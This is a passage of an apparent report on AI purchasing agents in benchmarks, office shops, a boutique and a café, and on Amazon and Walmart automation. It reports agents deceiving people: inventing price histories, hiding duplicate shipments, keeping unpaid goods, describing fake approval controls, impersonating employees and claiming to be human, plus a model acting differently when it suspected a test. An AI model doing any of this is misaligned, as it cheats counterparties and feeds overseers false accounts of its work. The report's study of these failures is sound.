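### Announcing a limit and enforcing one

A firm might try to fix this by telling the agent about its budget more clearly. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a randomised experiment on agents that repair faulty programs. Some runs had practically no limit, and others ended automatically after roughly two attempts' worth of tokens. In the limited runs, agents received either no message about the limit, a sentence stating it, or an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo.

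The main model, Qwen3-coder-30B, repaired 73.5% of the programs without a token limit and 53.5% with a limit it wasn't told about. Announcing the limit raised the second figure to 57.9%, but adding an irrelevant sentence instead, as a placebo, raised it to 60.7%. A running countdown of the remaining tokens also did no better than an irrelevant line (58.0% against 58.7%). Without the placebo, these gains could have been mistaken for evidence that agents budget better when they know their budget.

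The enforced limit did reduce tokens per repaired program, from 13,720 to 1,179, but it also made each run 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The limited runs used about 9,460 fewer tokens each, which saves about 5 cents a run at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. At that price, the limit is worthwhile only if a repaired program is worth less than about 24 cents.

Nabi and colleagues tested only small open models on short programming tasks, and they set budgets in tokens, which an agent can't easily count as it uses them. An agent can add up what it has spent on purchases, so telling it a purchase budget may work better than telling it a token budget. A firm doesn't have to rely on the agent to stay within a purchase budget, though, because payment software can refuse any charge that would exceed the limit.

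### A simulated year of running a shop

Running a shop combines paying, bargaining and budgeting, since money tied up in stock can't pay for anything else. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by message, pays for stock, sets prices and ships orders. Fixed formulas determine how much customers buy and which prices a supplier accepts, so an agent can't talk a supplier into selling below its minimum. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are dishonest. Each model ran the year five times, and the table gives averages for seven of the models.

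| Model | Assets after a year | Bargaining score | Share of order spending that went to dishonest suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 0.672 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 0.772 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 0.700 | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 0.713 | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.811 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
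| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 0.596 | 17.2% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | 0.625 | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

Fifteen of the 18 models made a profit. The profits depend on the simulation's rules about demand, and the study included no human shopkeepers for comparison, so the profits can be used to rank the models but don't show whether any of them is good at the job. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

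The bargaining score is

(market price − price paid) / (market price − supplier's minimum),

so it is 1 if the agent pays the least the supplier would accept and 0 if it pays the market price. For one product, the market price was ¥199.75, the supplier's hidden minimum was ¥101.27 and its opening quote was ¥149.81. Accepting the first offer scores about 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7's average of 0.811, the highest, would mean paying about ¥120 for this product, and Kimi K2.6's 0.596, the lowest, would mean paying ¥141. The weakest bargainer therefore got only about ¥9 off the opening quote.

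Good bargaining didn't lead to the highest profit. Opus 4.7 bargained best and paid almost nothing to dishonest suppliers, but it ended with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's assets. Sol could afford to lose money to cheats because most scams still left it with goods to sell. Some dishonest suppliers charged inflated prices that an honest supplier might also have quoted, and others delivered only 60–70% of the order. A firm that judged its purchasing agent by profit alone might not notice that nearly a fifth of its order spending was going to cheats.

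The agents also learned little from their own purchases. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down as the year went on, even though a buyer who has paid ¥120 for a product knows that the supplier will accept that price. Older messages dropped out of the agents' working memory. The agents could keep permanent notes, but only 2.1% of their actions involved doing so. Fan and colleagues can't say how much of the problem this forgetting explains, but a firm could guard against it by having its purchasing system show the agent the best previous price.

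Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, typically after the agent had bought stock that it couldn't sell. Timing made this worse, because suppliers required immediate payment, while revenue took nine days to clear after shipping and the agent then had to transfer it to the bank account itself. A run ended after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had cleared. Agents were overdrawn on 177 days in total, and on 66 of those they had enough money in the sales account to cover the shortfall but hadn't transferred it.

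In Vending-Bench (2025), agents ran one simulated vending machine and often lost track of what they were doing over a long run. Its successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full year and scores agents on their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026, turning $500 into an average of $15,515. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while the older Opus 5 made $11,182.

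In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The same model had the lowest waste in *Agent Money Benchmark*, so its rank here may partly reflect how it acts when it suspects a test. If so, the result is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

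Some agents cheated their suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories while bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These tactics raise the final balance in a simulation, but a real supplier would eventually ask for its money, so auditors should check an agent's records for missing payments as well as excessive ones.

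### Errors that simple checks would catch

Chen and colleagues assign each of the 175 failed payment runs one main cause. Duplicate payments account for 55, charges above the list price for 55, and expired quotes or unapproved sellers for 10. Software could have blocked the wrong payment in these 120 runs (69% of the failures) by comparing the charge with past receipts, the price list, the quote's expiry date and a list of approved sellers. Under the break-even rule for reviews, these checks are cheap enough to run on every order.

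| Error | Simple check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Paying twice | Match each payment to an order number and a delivery | Whether an unusual second order is genuine |
| Paying too much | Compare the charge with the listed or agreed price | Whether the listed price is fair |
| Paying for missing goods | Count the delivery before paying | Whether the goods are any good |
| Running out of cash | Project spending and move available money automatically | How much stock will sell |
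| Running up inference costs | Cap the cost per task | Whether a little more work would succeed |

The checks need good records. A duplicate check that looks only at the seller and the amount would block a second payment from a firm that has hired 40 more people and wants 40 more chairs. After a check blocks a payment, the agent still has to find another seller, as Opus did with the company filing, or ask someone.

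Plausible prices and poor quality are the hardest problems to automate. Some suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* inflated their prices but stayed within the range that honest suppliers charged. A price list wouldn't expose them, although quotes from competitors might. In the same benchmark, 53% of the money paid to dishonest suppliers went on defective goods. A three-way match of order, receipt and invoice can confirm that 40 chairs arrived, but it can't detect that they will break within a month. Someone has to connect the later complaints with the supplier and decide whether to order again. This matters because 943 of the 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers were among two or more that the agent made with the same supplier for the same product.

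Budget caps leave a similar decision to the budget holder. Software can stop an agent at $10,000 of purchases or $2 of inference, and the agent's own forecast can help stop a hopeless task earlier. But a cap applies equally to an agent that is wasting money and one that is about to find a much better deal. The models in *BAGEN* were optimistic about their own failing runs, so an agent's request for more money is weak evidence that it should get more. The budget holder has to judge what the extra spending is likely to achieve, and raising the limit means setting a new budget rather than allocating an existing one.

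## Trials with real goods and money

In a simulation, suppliers follow formulas and nobody has to use what the agent buys. Since 2025, agents have also handled real goods and money, trading people's belongings, stocking office fridges, and running a boutique and a café. The best-documented trials come from Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which runs the Vending-Bench simulations and wants other businesses to use its agents. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, though both have published many failures.

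### A market for used belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus the value of what they had sold and minus the value of what they had bought. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

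Anthropic's experiment used the third degree of handover, with a $100 limit and no approval of individual purchases. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The interviews took less than 12 hours in total, or under four minutes per deal. Few people could sell a $12 item by hand with so little effort, so many of these deals probably wouldn't have happened without agents. That fits the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that agents will take on bargains nobody would otherwise attempt.

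Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to a real exchange of goods, and participants didn't know which it was until they had answered a survey about all four. Because models were assigned at random, keener bargainers choosing the better model can't explain the results.

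### What the stronger model was worth

To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the markets, using the model

price = item + market + *a* × *S* + *b* × *B*.

*S* is 1 if Opus represents the seller and 0 if Haiku does, and *B* is defined the same way for the buyer. The item term accounts for what the item is worth, and the market term accounts for differences between the four markets. The first two rows of the table give *a* and *b*. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

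| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Each price effect is about a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05, which a few expensive items pull up. The two effects add up when one model sells to the other, so the same item would cost $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

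Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 effect in the table, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the two groups bought. Even the smaller estimates may be somewhat high, because they cover only deals that went through, and Opus may have been better at finding people willing to pay more or accept less.

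A firm shouldn't expect to save an eighth on its 40 chairs by upgrading its agent. A broken bike has no standard price, which leaves a lot to bargain over, whereas several sellers may list the same chair at about $250. Because both models came from Anthropic, the trial can't test Liang and Xu's view that a negotiating model's provider predicts its share better than its capability does.

The tone of people's instructions made little difference. Some asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which accounted for almost all of the gain. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less. Anthropic notes that this somewhat conflicts with Imas and colleagues' finding that prompts explained most of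 the variation in bargaining results. One possible reason is that participants in the Imas study could test and revise their prompts, while Anthropic's employees stated a preference in a short interview and never saw how it worked.

### An unnoticed disadvantage

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices but didn't rate their deals as less fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked what they had bought and sold in each without knowing which model had represented them. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

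Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this. With only 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness ratings support the conclusion better, though someone who pays $22 instead of $20 for a used item may get a worse deal that is still fair.

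In one respect, the disadvantage was easier to notice in the trial than it would be in a company, because participants saw the results of all four markets. A firm sees only the price its own agent paid, so a purchasing manager who gets the chairs for $240 can't tell from the price that a better agent would have got them for $230. She could find out by having a second model negotiate in simulation against the same kind of seller, or by getting an independent quote on a few orders.

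### The second snowboard

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had correctly worked out his taste, but the interview hadn't covered what he owned, and the agent couldn't ask him later.

Better bargaining wouldn't have helped, because he already owned the same snowboard. The agent needed either a list of what he owned or permission to ask him one question before buying. A firm has the same problem if its agent has a record of which chair a department likes but not of the 40 spares in the basement. An up-to-date inventory would fix that case. Other reasons not to buy, such as an upcoming move or a plan for half the team to work from home, may be known only to the requester.

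Anthropic didn't measure this kind of regret, which is the main thing that real goods can add to a laboratory test. Participants filled in the survey before they learned which deals were real and before they received anything, so their satisfaction reflects descriptions and prices, not the goods. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such an agent, a fairly high share for a service that had mostly traded cheap second-hand goods.

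### Buying and pricing in an office fridge

Running a shop tests an agent over a longer period, because its earlier orders affect its later decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's office for about a month, selling from a small fridge and some baskets of snacks. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The customers were real, but Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, and the agent's emails reached no one outside the experiment.

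The agent did reasonably well as a buyer. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also reordered goods that were running low. Its clearest buying mistake was not acting on a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. It said only that it would keep the request in mind.

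The agent lost money mainly as a seller. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it began stocking metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what they cost. Its largest loss came from buying many of them and selling them for less than it had paid. It handed out discount codes to anyone who argued for one, gave some goods away, and charged $3 for Coke Zero that staff could get free from the fridge next to it. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

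The agent lost money on the cubes because it committed to a price before looking up the facts, and the same habit could lead a purchasing agent to accept a supplier's quote without checking other prices. Discounts and giveaways can't hurt a purchasing department directly, since it has nothing to sell. The invented payment account is also worrying, because an agent that makes up where customers should send money might also make up where the firm should send its own.

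Purchasing also depends on supplier relationships, and the agent nearly damaged its only one. It made up a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed for a while to be a human who would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

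### Better tools, a checklist and an AI boss

The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a period when newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop. The agent could now also see what it had paid for each item in stock, track customers and orders with software, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. The shop added machines in New York and London, and weeks in which it sold at a loss largely disappeared.

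Since Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions, nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic gives much of the credit to requiring the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Customers had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

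The agent was at the third degree of handover for pricing but only the second for buying. Anthropic deliberately gave it no access to payment, so that it always had to check with a person before making a purchase. The trial therefore can't show how many bad orders the agent would have placed alone.

Anthropic also added an AI supervisor, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

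The CEO agent that supervised the shopkeeper ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Its reviews were cheap but caught few errors, because whatever fooled one agent tended to fool the other. An employee proposed that the shop sell him onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 per pound, or $260, with one side paying the other if the market price turned out different. Neither agent saw a problem. The CEO cancelled the plan after another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

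Anthropic also gave Wall Street Journal reporters a machine to attack. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the reporters persuaded the agent to give away snacks and even a PlayStation 5. So the improvements worked well with customers who wanted to buy something, but much less well with people trying to fool the agent.

### Controls that didn't exist

*Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven similar machines that Andon Labs ran in the offices of AI and related businesses, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent ran a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. By its own count, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000 to supply. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders before buying any of the goods.

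Two other incidents are more relevant to a purchasing department. An agent running on GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used an internal script to fill an Amazon cart and then stopped at the last page, where a person had to click to keep "card use under Finance oversight". No such script existed, but when staff questioned the agent, it gave a name for the script and listed its inputs. Another agent, running on a small open model, said that a four-person team reviewed every price change, and it made up names for all four when a customer asked.

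Both agents had invented a control that sounded like good practice. If an auditor had asked them how the firm approves purchases, they would have given a detailed but false answer. A firm should therefore verify approvals using the payment system's log, never the agent's description. In a third case, human review stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million.

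These agents ran on models from 2025, and the results soon improved. Andon Labs' vending business was making money by the end of that year, according to a Korean news report (유, 2026, *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?"*).

### A boutique and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with rent and staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a corporate credit card. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had to open the shop for less than $100,000 and make a profit, although the founders didn't expect it to make much. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna chose the products, set the prices and dealt with suppliers, while human attendants served customers and filled the shelves.

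This trial came much closer to full delegation than the office fridge, and the agent again made bad purchases. It bought too many candles, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests, and too many toilet seat covers, according to Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. It also failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

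Luna had to deal with sellers who were free to ignore it. *On Running a Real Business*, a page for the shop's website written in Luna's voice after 13 days, lists "vendors who ghost me" among the agent's difficulties. Simulated suppliers normally reply, so benchmarks rarely test whether an agent will chase a silent seller, wait or go elsewhere. The page also mentions consignment deals, in which a shop pays the maker only after an item sells. This arrangement suits a shop that can't yet predict demand, and it would have prevented many of the bankruptcies in *E-Commerce Bench*.

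Memory remained a weakness. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An agent that forgets its own attendance policy could also forget a spending rule, which is another reason to put such rules in the payment software.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, where an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, bought supplies. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they said the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, although the sandwiches needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays these stories from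 Andon Labs and adds that the baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Other orders were for useful things in the wrong quantity. PC Gamer lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Mona had found bakeries and arranged contracts with them, but it sometimes ordered far too much bread. On other days it ordered none, and the café had no sandwiches. A simple reordering rule would have handled the bread better. The eggs are a harder problem, because the agent needed a fact about the kitchen that nobody had written down. In both cases the supplier delivered what the agent had ordered, so a three-way match would not have flagged either order.

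PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) and PC Gamer report that by May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget that had started above $21,000. The PYMNTS headline therefore overstates the café's success, although some of the money spent presumably went on equipment that will last for years. PYMNTS also reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An agent that did this in purchasing could make it look as though a person had approved an order.

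By late November, neither the boutique nor the café had made a profit, which 유 attributes to high rents and wages. Andon Labs had by then opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform on which its agents would run other people's businesses. It expects software businesses to do best because they have no physical stock. Owners would supervise through a managing agent called Andonos. Given the experience with Seymour Cash, prospective customers might ask whether Andonos runs on a different model from the agents it manages.

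### Small purchases and friendly sellers

All of these trials involved small orders. The average deal in Anthropic's market was worth about $20, so the results are most useful for tail spend, where a firm can tolerate some wasted purchases. They provide little evidence about a $2 million contract, even though an agent might handle the conversation in the same way.

The people who tried to cheat the agents were nearly always customers. In the used-goods market, the sellers were colleagues who would meet the buyers in person a few days later, and their agents had no instructions to deceive anyone. The café's suppliers delivered the absurd quantities that Mona ordered, but no published account describes them sending false invoices or defective goods. An agent that lets customers talk its prices down could plausibly also let suppliers talk it into paying more, since Anthropic and Andon Labs both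 blame such concessions on training that makes models too eager to please. *Agent Money Benchmark*, which includes dishonest sellers, provides better evidence of this than any real shop has so far.

The participants were unusual too. Anthropic's traders were volunteers from an AI company spending their employer's money, and many of the office customers were trying to break the agent for fun. Some people visit the boutique out of curiosity about the AI, and according to Luna's own page, novelty brings people in only once. Sales in the first months may therefore make the boutique's choice of stock look better than it is.

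The biggest gap in these trials is that no human buyer did the same job for comparison. Anthropic could have added a fifth market in which the same 69 people haggled for themselves, then compared prices, time spent and regretted purchases. Andon Labs could give a first-time café manager the same $21,000. New managers also order too much bread and lose money in their first month, so the café's losses alone don't show that Mona is worse at the job than a beginner. Mona's egg order is stronger evidence, because anyone who had stood in the kitchen would have known it had no stove.

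## Companies that automated ordering and supplier negotiation

Large companies have let software handle far more buying than an office fridge or café requires. Amazon's ordering system directs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods, and Walmart, Maersk and Honeywell have let software bargain with thousands of suppliers. Amazon's system consists of forecasting and optimising algorithms, and the chatbots at Walmart and Maersk were deterministic, at least at first. These cases are therefore better evidence of what firms are willing to hand over to software than of how well a language model buys.

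### How Amazon's buyers gave up ordering

Amazon's human buyers were called vendor managers. A vendor manager for Tide, for example, decided how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, agreed a price with Tide, and placed the orders. In 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that year as director of machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked on perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products but failed on those that people bought only occasionally. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what the human buyers had actually achieved.

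Amazon first showed its forecasts to vendor managers as advice. *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own account on Amazon Science, describes randomised trials in which software managed some products in a category and people managed the rest. Buyers could override the software but did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014, someone at a high-level meeting proposed fully automating whole categories. Another participant predicted that "all hell will break loose", but Amazon went ahead. It reports that products were in stock more often and that costs fell, but gives no figures.

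In 2015 Amazon's programme took the name "Hands off the Wheel". Senior managers set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that software should perform instead, and some manual changes now needed a category manager's approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a Bloomberg story from 2018, describes how a vendor manager could at first raise an order if a brand mentioned a coming advertising campaign. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify it. The pressure to automate made people reluctant to try, so buyers kept some formal authority over orders but had very little in practice.

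These targets also make Amazon's later override rate hard to interpret, because a buyer who has to explain every change may leave a bad order alone. The low rate in the early trials, before the targets existed, is better evidence that buyers agreed with the software.

Amazon later automated some negotiation with suppliers too. Around 2016, it moved talks about "lightning deals", its short sales of popular goods, to a web portal. A supplier such as a handbag maker would log in and enter an offer, and the software decided whether to accept it and how many bags to buy. This replaced bargaining with a yes-or-no decision, which is much easier to automate.

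People still seem to handle Amazon's larger supplier negotiations. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Seeks Supplier Discounts Amid Ongoing Tariff Fight*, Amazon says that its annual vendor negotiation cycles have not changed. MerchantSpring's *The 2025 AVN War*, a blog post for Amazon's suppliers, lists complaints about the 2025 round, including that vendor managers ignored emails and delayed meetings. The blog advises suppliers, so it is a weak source on Amazon's conduct, but the complaints imply that software had not replaced all of the vendor managers.

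### Software compared with software

Amazon had to replace its first automated system within a few years. It decided in 2016 that the system couldn't support same-day delivery, tested a new one in three live experiments between 2018 and 2020, and put it into use in 2020. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon’s inventory planning system* reports that the first experiment cut costs and that in the second "most things didn't work as expected". A smaller firm would have trouble recovering from a failed experiment on its real stock.

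By 2022, researchers were comparing new ordering software with existing software rather than with people. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) tested a new ordering algorithm at what it describes as one of the largest supply chains in the world, randomly dividing 10,000 products between the algorithm and the existing production software for 26 weeks. The new algorithm held about 12% less inventory with no significant loss of revenue. This is strong evidence that it was better than the existing software, but the test can't show how either would compare with a human buyer.

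*DeepStock* (2026) describes similar software at the Chinese company Alibaba, which owns the stock of more than 100,000 products on its Tmall shopping site. The software learns from experience, but its designers push it towards a classic "base-stock" rule, under which a firm orders enough to bring its stock up to a target. With a target of 50 chairs and 32 in stock, the firm would order 18. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that learning algorithms without such a constraint can produce orders that are hard to interpret. It also reports Alibaba's estimate that lower inventory freed hundreds of millions of renminbi. That figure is based on a comparison with the previous year, so some of the change may have other causes.

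### What became of the vendor managers

Kantrowitz reports in a second excerpt on TheWrap that Amazon kept the vendor managers' jobs but made the managers "more auditors than doers". Herbrich says they stopped deciding how many units to buy and started looking for errors in the data the software used. For example, when forecasts for white socks went wrong, a review found that Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. Once staff standardised the colours, the forecasts recovered.

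Kantrowitz looked up the vendor managers on LinkedIn and found that many had moved within the company to become program managers or product managers, who develop new services. Others went to work for the brands that sell on Amazon. A former vendor manager whom he calls "Tim" said that he had friends in categories where teams had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years. That is the only figure on team size in either excerpt, and it comes from one anonymous source. Elaine Kwon, who left in 2016, was fairly positive about the software and told Bloomberg that "it's a better model".

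Software was probably not the only reason the teams shrank. Amazon also runs a marketplace, where other firms choose what to stock and bear the risk if it doesn't sell. The Bloomberg story reports that sales on the marketplace overtook those of the retail team in 2015, and that one marketplace employee could achieve faster growth than 15 people in a retail category. Amazon doesn't need buyers for goods sold this way, so marketplace sellers may have taken over the work of some of the nine missing people in Tim's example.

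The software also did work that Amazon probably wouldn't have hired people to do. Herbrich said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson warned against taking these numbers at face value. Managing 20 million products would take 50,000 vendor managers at 400 products each, but only 2,000 at 10,000 each. Without automation, Amazon would more likely have sold fewer products than hired the other 48,000 people.

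### When it helps to overrule the software

Amazon discouraged overrides because its managers believed that the software was usually right. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested that belief at an American car parts retailer. A tool flagged poorly selling parts for removal from the retailer's shops, and buyers rejected more than half of its suggestions. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random.

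When buyers overrode the software, they reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were older. If new parts had earned a tenth of the profit, for instance, the overrides would have reduced profit on the rest by about 9%. A retailer could then gain about 2.3% over using the software alone by letting buyers override it only on new parts.

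The likely explanation is that new parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, while buyers can ask suppliers about them. Car dealers handle repairs during the warranty period and buy parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch, so manufacturers learn which parts fail before independent shops do. Buyers told the researchers that they often talk to suppliers about this.

In a later experiment, buyers at a spare-parts chain could adjust the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm instead of changing its decisions. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). If a buyer hears that a certain pump is failing early, for example, she can raise the forecast from 30 pumps to 45 and let the software calculate the order from current stock and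 storage costs. If she overrides the order itself, she has to redo that calculation in her head.

The gap between −5.77% and +4.92% does not cleanly measure the advantage of changing inputs, because the experiments also differed in that one was about removing products and the other was about stock levels. But the second result fits what Herbrich describes at Amazon, where vendor managers went from choosing quantities to correcting the data.

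Kesavan and colleagues also warn against judging buyers by the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose a shop orders exactly what it forecasts, each missed sale costs it $40, and each leftover part costs $5. If customers want ten parts, a forecast of seven is off by three and costs the shop $120. A forecast of 14 costs only $20, but a firm that scored its buyers on accuracy would rate it worse because it is off by four.

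Some overrides contain no useful information. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store managers, found that they constantly put off orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. Amazon's rule that buyers must justify an override probably prevents many such changes. It may also stop buyers from acting on something they heard from a supplier but can't prove, which could be expensive for new products.

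### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

Ordering software decides how much to buy, usually on terms already agreed. Walmart uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate terms with suppliers in writing. The first trial, at Walmart Canada in 2021, lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from finance, treasury and legal, according to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which draws on a Harvard Business Review article. The suppliers were small and provided goods and services for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

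People chose the suppliers and the permitted trade-offs before Walmart's chatbot wrote its first message. MIT Sloan Management Review lists earlier payment in return for a discount, 60 days' written notice instead of a clause that let Walmart end the contract whenever it liked, and a chance to sell Walmart a wider range of products. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply chain professionals' association ASCM, adds that the software had precise limits on what it could concede. A person at the supplier then chose among the alternatives or made a counter-offer.

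This was the third degree of handover, with tight limits. The software could decide how to split a small concession with a cart supplier, but it could not decide whether Walmart needed carts.

### The pilot's figures and their later versions

Walmart's negotiation chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the negotiated spending and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days.

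The 64% could mean that 64 of the 100 invited suppliers signed, or that 57 of the 89 participants did. Talking Logistics uses the first reading, but it inserted the reference to invited suppliers into its quotation from Harvard Business Review. ASCM uses the second. If the first is correct, 72% of participants signed.

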